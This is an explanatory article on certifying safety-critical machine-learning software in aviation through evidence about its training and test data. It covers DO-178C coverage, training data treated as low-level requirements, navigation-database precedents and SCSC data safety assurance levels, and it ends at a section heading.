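# Certifying machine-learning software through its data, with assurance proportional to each data set's importance

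## How is safety-critical software certified, and where does machine learning depart from it?

Safety-critical software, which runs in aircraft, cars and medical devices, is software whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. In the most tightly regulated fields, it may not enter service without certification, a formal decision by an authority, or a body acting for one, that the product meets the rules for its intended use. Certification rests on assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the software has the properties safety requires. For conventional programs, engineers get most of this evidence by tracing the code back to written requirements and testing it against them.

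Machine-learning software takes its behaviour largely from examples, so engineers cannot trace that behaviour from written requirements to code in the usual way. Some engineers therefore propose certifying such software mainly through evidence about the data used to train and test it, with the most rigour for the data sets that matter most to safety. The idea has no single founding text and draws on British work on data safety, aviation standards and research on assuring machine learning. The case for it depends on what conventional certification proves and where it stops working for machine learning.

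### One function, from hazard to test

Civil aviation has an exemplary safety record and a detailed software standard, DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. The running example here is an invented function, the software that allows an airliner's thrust reversers to open. Reversers redirect engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing.

Certification starts outside the software, with a safety assessment in which engineers ask what happens if the function goes wrong. A thrust reverser that opens in flight can make the aircraft uncontrollable, so they class that failure as catastrophic. The class fixes an assurance level, which sets how rigorously the developers must work and how much evidence they must produce, but is not itself evidence about the program. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* matches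 the five levels to five classes of hazard: catastrophic (level A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) and no safety effect (E).

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, count 43 verification objectives in DO-178C. Only a limited subset applies at level D, while software for thrust reversers must meet all 43.

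The next step is to write a high-level requirement, such as "The software shall permit deployment only when the aircraft is on the ground." Reviewers compare it with the requirements for the whole system and with the hazard analysis. If they do this well, they have reason to believe the programmers are about to build the right thing.

"On the ground" is still too vague to program, so the developers refine it into a low-level requirement, detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code: "Set permission to true if the left and right main-wheel sensors both report weight on the wheels; otherwise set it to false." They link the two requirements in both directions. Tracing the links downwards shows that the developers dropped nothing the system needs, and tracing them upwards shows that every detail of the design has a reason. The developers then write a single line of code, `permit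 = left AND right`, and link it to the low-level requirement in the same way.

Testers now write tests from the requirements, because tests written from the code would tend to confirm whatever the code does. A passing test is evidence of correct behaviour for one input, but not of code that the test never ran, so the testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that their tests exercise. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B every decision must also evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires every condition inside a decision to take each of its values and the testers to show that it can change the result on its own. For `left AND right` that takes three tests: both wheels down, only the left, and only the right. If the programmer had typed OR by mistake, the one-wheel tests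 would have failed.

Coverage helps a certifier when the tests pass but some code has not run. *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* (2021), by Ashmore and Banks of Dstl, the British defence laboratory, lists the possible explanations. The software may be right and the requirements incomplete, the software may contain behaviour nobody asked for, or the test set may be too small. When no unexecuted code remains, the certifier has reason to think that the requirements describe both what the software does and what it does not do.

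Ashmore and Banks warn that even full coverage does not guarantee error-free code and that testing may not expose an incomplete requirement. For example, a gentle touchdown on a wet runway might leave one wheel sensor unloaded. The reversers would then stay shut when the pilots need them, even though the software passes every test above. The method also works only if the requirements are complete, the developers can break them down step by step, and the program's behaviour follows closely from the structure of its code.

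### How a supervised model gets its behaviour

The same aircraft might use a neural network to detect debris on the runway from camera images, an application that Dmitriev and colleagues list. The high-level requirement is easy to write, but the low-level one is not, because nobody knows how to define debris in terms of pixels. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA paper by Goodloe, gives the example of a classifier for pictures of birds. Its developers may have gigabytes of examples, but it is unclear what would count as a specification of a hummingbird.

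Supervised learning uses labelled examples in place of the missing definition. The developers collect runway images, and people label each one "debris" or "clear". The developers then choose a type of model, in this case a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. They also choose a loss function, which measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. A training algorithm goes through the images and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. After training, the weights contain nearly everything that distinguishes a debris detector from other networks with the same structure.

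Developers use three data sets. The algorithm sets the model's weights from the training data. Developers use the validation data to tune and choose between models, for instance to decide how many layers the network should have or how large each adjustment to the weights should be. They keep the test data apart from both and use them to judge the finished model. Some standards and papers call this last set verification data. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, add that it may contain cases picked to check a particular point, which would be out of place in the training data. If the model does badly, the developers collect more data or train it again. The test data are kept separate because a model can score well on familiar images by fitting their incidental features. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes the test, they are using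 the test data as validation data.

Machine learning, software engineering and safety engineering use the word "validation" differently. In machine learning, as Ashmore and colleagues explain in a footnote, it means the frequent evaluation that the development team carries out during training to calibrate the algorithm. In software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether the system meets its users' needs, and safety engineers use it for checking that the requirements are the right ones. A model can therefore pass validation in the machine-learning sense without anyone having independently assessed whether it meets its users' needs.

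Judging whether any of these sets is good enough requires defining the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is allowed to work, such as weather, light and location. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) splits it into an operational domain for the whole system and an operational design domain for the machine-learning part. The operational design domain includes ranges and distributions for each condition. A data set's representativeness is how closely it matches the frequencies of the conditions met in operation, and its completeness is how far it covers every condition in the domain, including rare ones.

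A data set that covers corner cases properly is less representative, because it has to contain more of them than occur in ordinary flying. EASA defines a corner case as a situation that is rare on at least two conditions at once. For example, if fog affects one landing in 100, a snow-covered runway affects one in 50, and the two are independent, both occur on one landing in 5,000. A perfectly representative set of 10,000 images would then contain about two of snow in fog, and a detector that failed on both and got everything else right would score 99.98%.

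### The same code, another job

In *Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-Traditional Software*, Lennon and Ashmore (2017) point out that the traditional certification process assumes the structure of the source code governs what the program does. This assumption fails for neural networks, where the code has much less effect, because developers could train the same generic software to perform two very different functions.

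The smallest possible network is enough to show this. It has one artificial neuron with two inputs, x₁ for the left wheel and x₂ for the right, each 1 if the sensor reports weight and 0 if it does not. The code computes

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and outputs 1, permission to open the reversers, if the total is greater than zero. Let training set both weights, w₁ and w₂, to 1. The constant b also comes from training. If the four possible inputs carry the correct labels, the algorithm may settle on b = −1.5. If someone has wrongly labelled the two one-wheel cases as safe, it may settle on b = −0.5.

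| Left wheel | Right wheel | Correct output | Output with b = −1.5 | Output with b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first network opens the reversers only when both wheels are down, and the second opens them when either wheel is down, but their code is identical. One test executes every statement. Two tests, one with neither wheel down and one with both down, satisfy even MC/DC, because the only decision in the code is whether one total exceeds zero. Both networks pass both tests. Full MC/DC for the handwritten version of the function would have required a test that distinguishes AND from OR.

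A competent tester would run all four inputs here and find the fault. Testing every input is impossible with a camera. The number of possible greyscale images of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has more than 24,000 digits. The tester must choose a tiny sample, and coverage no longer helps to show whether that sample is adequate. Dmitriev and colleagues quote a finding that one randomly picked input exercised 100% of a network's code. The avionics maker Collins Aerospace (2023) likewise concluded in a presentation that full coverage is too easy to reach and cannot detect unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data.

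Researchers have tried to adapt coverage to neural networks by counting neurons instead of lines of code. Early versions record which neurons a set of tests activates, and later ones record how neurons in one layer affect the next. Ashmore and Banks reviewed these measures and found that none of the properties that make coverage useful for traditional software carries over, partly because the link between a neuron's activity and the network's behaviour is indirect and poorly understood. However, they found that developers could use the measures to compare the training and verification sets by the activity each produces in the network, or to judge whether collecting more training data is worthwhile.

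Machine learning also breaks the traceability between requirements. A conventional designer derives each lower-level requirement from the one above and can explain the step. With a learned system, the FAA observes, the trained algorithm is itself the lower-level requirement, and nobody can trace its thousands of weights to anything higher. Dmitriev and colleagues also treat the trained network as the low-level requirement, but point out that DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, which covers minor functions. They conclude that a level D network can meet every applicable objective today. The argument works, but only because DO-178C does not require this traceability at level D, as it does from level C upwards.

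DO-178C has a category for data that changes a program's behaviour without changing its code, such as configuration tables. Dmitriev and colleagues considered treating a neural network's weights this way but rejected the idea, because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the data. That is practical for a short table but, in their view, impossible for a large network.

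Machine learning departs further from conventional certification in some applications than in others. Goodloe notes that engineers already know how to build collision-avoidance systems by conventional means, so they can write precise specifications for a learned version and test against them. The departure is greatest for perception, where the only specification available is a large set of examples. Goodloe prefers to keep to systems with precise specifications. Certifying perception systems before such specifications exist would require evidence from another source.

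### The industry's account of the gap, and why it began with fixed models

In 2021, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published its first document after two years of work. SAE issued it as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), or AIR6988, and EUROCAE as *ER-022* (2021). The document reviews the existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems, assesses whether they are compatible with a typical machine-learning development, and lists the concerns that a new standard would have to settle. EUROCAE describes it as a gap analysis of how and why the existing standards "cannot be reliably used". Warwick reported for Aviation Week, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, that the committee found them inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and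 concluded that the industry would need new means of compliance. The committee then drafted its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

The gap has been slow to close. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 US research project, still recommends developing new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

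The committee's first standard covers only frozen models built through supervised learning, according to a glossary by the trade publication The Air Current. A frozen, or fixed, model's weights stop changing before it enters service. The FAA calls this "learned AI" and contrasts it with "learning AI", which keeps adjusting itself in operation. EASA calls learning before service "offline learning" and learning in operation "online learning".

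Starting with fixed models is practical because the developer can finish the assurance work before release, on the same model that will fly. The developer can repeat that work for each update, though this limits how often updates can come. A model that keeps learning produces new versions that nobody can qualify one by one, so the developer would have to assure the learning process itself, including the risk that the system learns something wrong and gets worse. The FAA treats that as a research topic. Proposals to certify through data also start with fixed models because the training set is finished, so an assessor can examine the same examples that produced the weights on board.

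## Why would a certifier examine the data rather than the code?

Safety standards for aircraft, cars and railways differ in their vocabulary and in the techniques they recommend. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly argued in 2013 that the same few principles lie beneath all of them. They state four, plus one that applies to the other four, so the set goes by the name "4+1":

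- **Principle 1:** developers define software safety requirements that address what the software could contribute to hazards in the whole system.
- **Principle 2:** they maintain the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into finer detail.
- **Principle 3:** the software satisfies the requirements.
- **Principle 4:** developers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software, including behaviour that no requirement foresaw.
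- **Principle 4+1:** the confidence established in all of this matches the software's contribution to risk.

Aviation's levels A to E apply Principle 4+1 to code, and proposals to grade data sets by their importance to safety extend the principle to data.

The case for examining data starts from Principle 2, which Hawkins and colleagues illustrate with an accident. On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320, Lufthansa Flight 2904, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The high-level requirement was valid. It said that the thrust reversers and spoilers, which slow the aircraft, should deploy only on the ground. The detailed requirements defined "on the ground" as a load of more than 12 tons on each main landing gear. The spoilers, but not the reversers, could also deploy if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The pilot had banked the aircraft to the right against an expected crosswind, but the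 wind was a tailwind, so the aircraft touched down on one gear, and that wheel slid over the water without spinning up. Neither system deployed, and the pilot could not override the software. The aircraft hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

The software had met its specification. The error arose in deriving the detailed requirement from the general one, and a trace link between the two would not have exposed it. Hawkins and colleagues find that all the standards require such links but do less to make developers record why a detailed requirement preserves the intent of the one above it.

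### Examples in place of low-level requirements

In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, a position paper from Dstl, Banks and Ashmore (2019) applied the 4+1 principles to learned software and concluded that current practice could adequately satisfy only Principles 1 and 4+1. Engineers can still work out what harm a debris detector might do and how much confidence they need in it, but they cannot specify its exact behaviour in low-level requirements, verify that behaviour, or predict it well enough to find all the hazards. Developers could add monitors to contain the network's mistakes, but Banks and Ashmore warn that this could cancel the benefit of using machine learning.

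Banks and Ashmore then separate requirements for the learning algorithm from requirements for the trained network. The learning algorithm is ordinary software, so developers can and should write high-level and low-level requirements for it in the usual way. The trained network's behaviour is harder to specify. If developers could write down exactly how the network should behave, Banks and Ashmore add, machine learning would arguably be the wrong choice for a safety function. (Goodloe would use machine learning only for functions whose behaviour cannot be specified exactly.) Since the training data determine what the network does, Banks and Ashmore propose treating them as an abstract form of the missing low-level requirements.

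The case for examining the data is strongest for the one-neuron network that controls the thrust reversers. If someone mislabels the two one-wheel cases, a reviewer who reads the code finds nothing wrong. Reading the weights might work when there are three of them, but a reviewer would learn nothing from three million. A reviewer who reads the four labelled examples immediately sees two wrong answers. The examples are the last development product that a person can compare with the intent of the high-level requirement.

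Other researchers hold a similar view. In *Sufficiency of training data*, guidance from the University of York, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson write that the data "encode the requirements" for the model. In *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification*, Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) compare the role of data in machine learning to that of binary code in a conventional system. They add that the data set may be the complete specification where developers can specify a behaviour only through input-output pairs.

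If training data take the place of low-level requirements, a certifier needs to know what to check in the data. DO-178C has seven checks for low-level requirements. Banks and Ashmore replace these checks with nine areas in which the developer must establish confidence in the data.

| Traditional check: the low-level requirements… | Area of confidence: the training data… |
|---|---|
| comply with the high-level requirements | are sufficient; address normal and robustness behaviours |
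| are accurate and consistent | are syntactically and semantically correct; are self-consistent |
| are compatible with the target computer | are compatible with the target computer |
| are verifiable | are verifiable |
| conform to standards | conform to standards |
| are traceable | relate to the intent of the high-level requirements |
| are algorithmically correct | relate to the intent of the high-level requirements; do not contain bias; are syntactically and semantically correct |

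Compatibility with the target computer (the one that runs the software in operation), verifiability and conformity to standards apply to data almost unchanged, although Banks and Ashmore concede that direct verification may be impossible when the data are used to train a general behaviour. Algorithmic correctness changes most, because instead of checking the mathematics of a formula, the reviewer has to ask whether the examples fit the purpose, whether they are biased, and whether each one is well formed and correctly labelled.

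Each of the seven traditional checks corresponds to at least one of Banks and Ashmore's nine areas of confidence, which they take as a sign that the nine areas are necessary, though not sufficient. But the mapping doesn't show that all nine are necessary, because every check would still have a counterpart without the areas on bias, robustness and self-consistency. The case for those three has to come from what goes wrong when developers neglect them, which Banks and Ashmore illustrate with an invented example.

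### A drone on a wet strip

The fictional system has to detect when a medium-sized drone has landed on an unprepared strip. The designers consider the usual undercarriage switch unworkable on such ground, so they use a neural network to classify the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. The network takes four inputs: vertical acceleration, horizontal acceleration, height from a laser altimeter, and airspeed. The developers record landings by a suitable light aircraft on various surfaces and in various conditions. Because such flights are expensive, they use a tool to generate a larger, synthetic data set from the recordings, and train the network on the synthetic data.

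The recorded landings relate to the intent of the high-level requirement almost by definition, though a reviewer should look closely at unusual ones. For the synthetic landings, the reviewer has to understand both the drone and the tool that made them. These landings can be biased because the crew could fly only in the weather they had, and the tool then amplifies whatever the recordings over-represent. If the reviewer finds conditions with few examples, the remedy may be to restrict where the drone can operate until the developers have more data.

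Robustness requires examples of broken sensors. Banks and Ashmore think it reasonable to expect one input in four to fail, so the data should include landings in which the altimeter reads 100 feet while everything else indicates a touchdown. They consider it unreasonable to train for three simultaneous failures. Staging real failures is dangerous, so most of these examples would be synthetic.

Self-consistency is the most revealing area to examine. Suppose the drone touches down very smoothly on wet ground. Reflections from the water make the laser altimeter read high, and the accelerometers register almost nothing. The inputs look like those of a drone in flight, but the correct label is "landing". Airspeed is little help because it barely changes at touchdown. If all four readings match those of a drone still in the air, no network can classify both cases correctly, since the same inputs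 always give the same output. More training or more data of the same kind will not help. Banks and Ashmore conclude that the designers may need to add another sensor.

Something similar happened at Warsaw, where a wet runway and an uneven touchdown also led the software to treat a landed aircraft as airborne. Reviewing the drone's data can expose the fault before anyone flies, because two nearly identical examples carry different labels, but only if someone recorded a smooth wet landing or thought to simulate one. Otherwise the data set is self-consistent, and the network will probably classify the landed drone as still flying. Reviewing examples therefore depends on the same foresight as reviewing written requirements. Banks and Ashmore use the classifier only as an illustration. They did not build it, and they discuss only the most significant of the nine areas.

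### Aviation already certifies some data

Existing practice also supports the conclusion that certifiers should examine data. Airliners carry navigation databases, and an error in one can endanger the aircraft. RTCA's standard for handling these databases, DO-200B, dates from 2015, and EUROCAE publishes it as ED-76A. It covers the chain from the data supplier, through the companies that process and package the data, to the airline.

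Picard and colleagues describe three sets of requirements in DO-200B. Data quality requirements cover accuracy, resolution, traceability, timeliness, completeness, format and assurance level, which here means confidence that nothing has corrupted the data. Data processing requirements cover procedures, version control, staff competence, tool qualification and cybersecurity. Quality management requirements cover the reviews and audits that check whether the other two sets are met.

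The FAA's *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016) explains how a supplier can show compliance and obtain a letter of acceptance. The FAA bases the letter on the supplier's quality requirements and processes, because verifying every item in such a large database would be impractical. The amount of checking depends on a "data process assurance level", which engineers derive from the safety assessment of the aircraft system. The supplier must audit itself at least once a year and report, within 72 hours, any confirmed error that could affect safety. In return, it can issue new data without seeking approval for a design change each time. Aircraft have relied on navigation databases since the 1970s, but the FAA had no means of overseeing them until 2005.

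The proposal to extend this kind of treatment to training data came from Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) report in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that an internal Xwing document of March 2021 proposed treating training data identically to "aeronautical design data". They add that the industry could extend DO-200B to machine-learning data. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing.

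The company's public framework does not cite DO-200B, but it does show what a developer would have to do. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, start by listing everything that affects a model's output: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the finished model, and the image it receives in flight. Only the image changes in operation, so the developer can fix and record the rest. That creates several duties:

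- List every external condition the system may meet, with the proportion in which it should occur, and collect data that span them.
- Keep every data set under version control, like code, with a digital fingerprint that reveals any change to an image or label.
- Record the data, code, initial weights and random seeds behind each training run, so that anyone can repeat it and get the same model byte for byte.
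- Collect the final test data on separate flights, preferably through an independent party, and be able to prove that none of them entered training.

Durand and colleagues also propose that a certification team control each data-collection campaign and withhold some of the images from developers. Gariel and colleagues tried their record-keeping on a detector of other aircraft, trained on 724 images and tested on 379. The detector reached an average precision of 79%. They built it to demonstrate the process and did not intend to certify it, so the trial shows that keeping such records is feasible on a small scale.

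The conditions of the FAA's letter of acceptance would add yearly audits and the 72-hour deadline for reporting errors. But correcting an error would be harder than it is for an airline with a wrong runway coordinate, which can load a corrected database. A developer with wrong labels has to retrain the network, which may change every weight, and then test it all again.

Picard and colleagues found that the comparison with navigation data only partly holds. In a flight management system, the code still defines the set of possible behaviours, so engineers can prove some properties without looking at the database. They can also derive the required precision of a runway's position from the required precision of the flight path. Completeness is easy to define, for example as all the runways at every airport in France. None of this is true of training images. The possible inputs are practically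 endless, so completeness becomes a question of sampling, and it is hard to calculate how accurate a label must be when the algorithm itself is learned from the data. Picard and colleagues therefore keep the general approach of DO-200B but propose a separate standard, requirement specification and verification plan for machine-learning data sets.

Training data never go on board the aircraft, unlike the configuration data that DO-178C calls "parameter data items", which otherwise look like a closer precedent. Under the objectives quoted in RTCA (2024), a parameter data file must be "correct and complete", and the developer must verify it. The file containing the weights does go on board, but Dmitriev and colleagues rejected the category as unworkable for that file. A developer cannot rely on a letter of acceptance for the process instead, because the FAA excludes parameter data items from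 that scheme.

The navigation precedent is therefore a good reason for a certifier to demand disciplined handling of training data, but not by itself a reason to believe that a network trained on well-handled data will behave correctly. That belief has to rest on the earlier claim that the data work as requirements.

### What examples leave open

A low-level requirement should leave the programmer nothing to decide, but examples almost always leave something open. Suppose the training set for the one-neuron network contains only two landings, one with neither wheel down (keep the reversers shut) and one with both down (open them). A network that opens the reversers only when both wheels are down fits these examples perfectly, and so does one that opens them when either wheel is down. Both labels are correct, so a reviewer would find no error in the data. Which network the developer gets depends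 on the training algorithm and its starting point.

With all four cases in the training set, the examples amount to a full specification, but even a full specification can fail if the model has the wrong structure. Suppose the neuron has to raise a warning when exactly one wheel reports weight. With weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b, the four correct examples require

b ≤ 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0, and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

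Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b, which is at least zero. That contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works, however good the data, and the developer needs a larger network.

Banks and Ashmore accept the general point, but they write that behaviour comes from the training data combined with the learning algorithm and the structure of the network. This makes the training software more important than Gariel and colleagues allow. Gariel and colleagues exempt it from traditional certification methods because it runs only on the ground and the developer checks the model it produces. But when the training examples are consistent with more than one behaviour, the training software determines which one the model learns, and the checks on the finished model have to catch a bad one. Following Banks and Ashmore's advice to write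 proper requirements for the learning algorithm is safer.

Dmitriev and colleagues instead give the role of low-level requirements to the trained network, which is a series of simple arithmetic operations that a programmer can turn directly into code. Both views have merit, because a conventional low-level requirement is clear enough for a reviewer to compare with its purpose and exact enough to program. In machine learning, people can read the data, but only the weights are exact enough to program. Data still matter to the certifier under Dmitriev and colleagues' approach. They suggest that developers could meet most of the verification objectives for low-level requirements by testing the network on data sets, but would then have to verify that those data sets are correct and complete.

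Durand and colleagues would give training data even less weight. They argue that the same training data could produce many different models, so a certifier needs to trace only the finished model and the test set, much as with hardware. They call tracing the training data a healthy internal practice that might not be critical for certification. Their argument is persuasive if the test set covers everything that matters. But if it has no smooth wet landings, the drone's network can pass without anyone learning how it handles them. The training data would at least show whether the network had been trained on such landings, and so where to test next.

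Training data are an incomplete specification of what the software should do, and the training algorithm and the network's structure fill in the rest. The data are still the best place to check Principle 2, whether the intent of the high-level requirement has reached the design, because a reviewer can't see this in the code or the weights. Banks and Ashmore limit their argument to that step. Principles 3 and 4 concern what the trained network does, so a certifier has to examine the network as well, and the software that trains and runs it still needs separate checks.

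## How can each data set be graded by its importance to safety?

A developer with a million labelled images can't examine each one as closely as a reviewer examines a line of level A code, so someone has to decide which data deserve the most care and defend that choice to a certifier. The most developed scheme comes from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network for safety engineers. Its working group on data, the *Data Safety Initiative*, first met in January 2013. The members agreed that safety standards didn't cover data thoroughly enough, although data had contributed to several incidents.

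The group's guidance covers data of all kinds, from railway signal layouts to patient records. The current edition, version 4.0 of SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), adapts the 4+1 principles to data. The last of them, renumbered as Principle 5, requires confidence to be commensurate with the data's contribution to system risk. Developers apply this principle by giving data a data safety assurance level (DSAL) from 0 to 4, which sets how rigorously they must demonstrate the properties that matter to safety. To claim conformance, they must assign and justify the levels, pass them down through the design, satisfy them, and produce evidence of matching rigour. For example, if images of snowy runways are at level 4, developers must pass that level down to the labels and the weather records used to select those images.

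The guidance is voluntary unless a standard or a company's own procedures require it. If an existing standard has its own objectives for data, those normally take precedence.

### The matrix and the five factors

The matrix and definitions below come from version 3.7 (SCSC, 2025), which sets out the whole method in one document. Version 4.0 puts the instructions for assigning levels in a second volume for practitioners, but SCSC describes the process as substantially unchanged.

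An assessor starts with a risk, usually that a data set loses a property the system needs, such as completeness, accuracy, traceability or fidelity (how well the data match the real thing). The assessor then judges how severe the resulting harm could be and how likely it is, and these two judgements determine the data set's level.

| Severity | Harm to people | High likelihood | Medium likelihood | Low likelihood |
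|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injury or discomfort to one or two | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | Minor injuries to several, or one serious injury | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Significant | Minor injuries to many, or a few serious injuries | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Major | Serious injuries to a number of people, or one death | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths | 4 | 4 | 3 |

"Major" is a graver word here than in aviation, where a major failure calls only for level C software.

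Likelihood is the awkward part, because a mislabelled image has no failure rate in the way that a pump does. SCSC therefore stresses that a DSAL is not a statistical measure. The assessor rates five factors instead:

| Factor | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity: how directly would an error lead to an accident? | A known use would very probably lead to one | A possible use could lead to one | Only by long and indirect routes |
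| Dependency: how far does the system rely on the data? | Completely | Indirectly | Little |
| Prevention: can developers guard against errors? | Hardly or not at all | Possibly | Easily |
| Detection: would anything else catch an error in time? | Little or no chance | Some other people or systems check | Many other people or systems check |
| Correction: can the system correct or work around an error? | Hardly or not at all | Possibly | Easily |

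The likelihood is the lowest valid rating, where "valid" means that the defence exists. If a developer could easily add a check on the data but has not done so, the assessor cannot rate prevention as Low. The assessor should always be able to judge proximity and dependency, but the other three factors help only where the defence is in place.

The level then determines which measures SCSC recommends. A developer may accept a level 0 risk with some justification. From level 1 upwards, SCSC highly recommends documenting where the data come from and what they are fit for, tracing the requirements for them, and recording compliance. It recommends a check by a separate person or system at level 3 and highly recommends one at level 4. SCSC lists spreadsheets and other informal ways of making test data as acceptable at levels 1 and 2, but no longer lists them at level 3.

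SCSC lists training data among its 25 categories of safety-related data, but its detailed tables of techniques cover only five categories, which include test data but not training data. Users may extend the tables, and a separate appendix gives advice on machine learning, but a developer who grades a training set at level 4 still has to choose most of the specific techniques.

### Grading the data for a runway camera

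In an invented example, a camera looks along the runway and a neural network warns the pilot of obstacles such as animals and debris. The risk to grade is that a fault in the data makes the network miss an obstacle and the aircraft hits it. False alarms, which might make a pilot abandon a safe landing, would be a separate risk with its own level. The developer has five data sets.

- **Ordinary training images** show runways in clear weather. Faults in them should come to light, because the test set has thousands of similar images, trial flights take place in similar weather, and the pilot can often see the obstacle anyway.
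- **Rare-weather training images** show fog and snow. The pilot needs the warning most in these conditions, and the people labelling the images can barely see the obstacles either. Collecting more may mean waiting for next winter.
- **Synthetic training images** come from a simulator that adds more fog and snow. Their labels are reliable because the simulator put the obstacle there, but simulated fog may not look like real fog to the network.
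- **A bought-in pretraining set** contains general photographs. The developer trains the network on them first, so that it can already pick out edges and shapes when it meets its first runway. The seller does not disclose how it collected or labelled them.
- **The test set** contains runway images in both clear and rare weather.

Suppose the camera first goes into a single-seat aircraft, where the worst outcome is one death (major), and later into an airliner, where the worst outcome is many deaths (catastrophic). The likelihood ratings stay the same so that only severity changes, though another assessor could reasonably dispute several of them.

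| Data set | Proximity | Dependency | Prevention | Detection | Correction | Lowest | Level if major | Level if catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | 2 | 3 |
| Rare weather | High | High | High | High | High | High | 4 | 4 |
| Synthetic | High | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | 3 | 4 |
| Pretraining | Low | Medium | High | Medium | High | Low | 2 | 3 |
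| Test | Medium | High | Medium | High | High | Medium | 3 | 4 |

No data set rates Low for correction, because correcting training data means retraining, and correcting the test set means repeating the tests.

For the single-seat aircraft, the rare-weather images receive a grade two levels above the ordinary ones, as a developer would want, even though they are probably the smallest of the training sets. Dividing the checking effort in proportion to the number of images would probably have given the ordinary images more checking than the rare-weather ones.

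### Why the grades bunch together at the top

For the airliner, the same five data sets fall only in levels 3 and 4, and three of them share the top grade. Different ratings could not have spread them across more levels, because the catastrophic row contains only these two.

The reason is that the scale runs out. Number the severities *s* from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and the likelihoods *l* from 0 (low) to 2 (high). All fifteen cells of the matrix then follow from

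level = *s* + *l* − 2,

with negative results raised to 0 and anything above 4 cut to 4. For a catastrophic outcome the formula gives 5, 4 and 3, and the cut merges the first two.

The two remaining levels, 3 and 4, also differ little in practice. SCSC gives the same advice at both levels for 12 of its 13 general measures. The exception is monitored, controlled or redundant processing of the data, which moves from recommended to highly recommended. Between levels 2 and 3, the advice changes for ten of the 13, including naming an owner for the data, recording how far each source can be trusted, and recording where test data came from. The detailed tables show a similar pattern, with the advice changing between levels 3 and 4 for only two of 15 techniques for producing test data. Grading therefore changes how the single-seat developer treats ordinary and rare-weather images, but has almost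 no effect on how the airliner developer treats them.

Being strict with every data set is defensible when many people could die. DO-178C likewise requires a level A program to meet every objective throughout. But the airliner developer has a limited budget, and the levels are little help in deciding whether to spend the next month photographing fog or rechecking labels on clear days. SCSC allows a project to tailor the matrix, provided someone reviews the changes and confirms that they suit the application. The developer could restore the missing level 5 and reserve it for rare weather, but would then have to work out what extra measures it should require.

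### Why a test set may need a high grade

An error in the test set can let the developer release a network that already overlooks deer, but it cannot cause that fault, because the network never learns from the test set. The test set is closer to evidence that the requirements have been met, so Banks and Ashmore's idea of data as low-level requirements does not fit it.

SCSC gives a similar example, an invented records system for community health services. The manufacturer first uses a set of test data to demonstrate a prototype. No clinician will act on the results, so the data are at level 0. Later it uses test data to show that the finished system works. If those data do not reflect the variety of real patients, acceptance tests could miss errors that delay someone's treatment. The manufacturer rates the severity as moderate and, because further trials in clinics should catch some errors,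 the likelihood as medium. Together, these ratings put the data at level 1. The level depends on what the data are used for, so the same data set can need a new grade when its use changes.

For fog and snow, the runway camera has no equivalent of the clinical trials. Its test set would rate High throughout, but an independent team can review the images, and harm would also require a faulty network. These two facts lower the rating to Medium, which still means level 3 in the single-seat aircraft and level 4 in the airliner.

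Another argument for grading the test set highly is that a weak one can make the grades of other data sets too low. The ordinary training images rate Low only because tests and trials would probably reveal their faults. If the developer can't count on that, the images rate at least Medium, and in the single-seat aircraft they rise from level 2 to level 3, where most of the recommended measures change. SCSC already applies this reasoning to software, requiring a program that checks data to meet the assurance level that the check calls for. By extension, a test set should have at least the level that any other data set would need without it.

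Independence between data sets is therefore important. SCSC warns against common items across data sets, including data from the same simulators, tools or environments. The warning applies especially to training data and the data for the final independent check, which SCSC calls "validation data". If one simulator produced the fog in both the training and test images, the network could pass by learning that simulator's fog. Guidance from the University of York also tells developers to generate verification data independently, repeating each data-management activity.

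### Critical, essential and routine data

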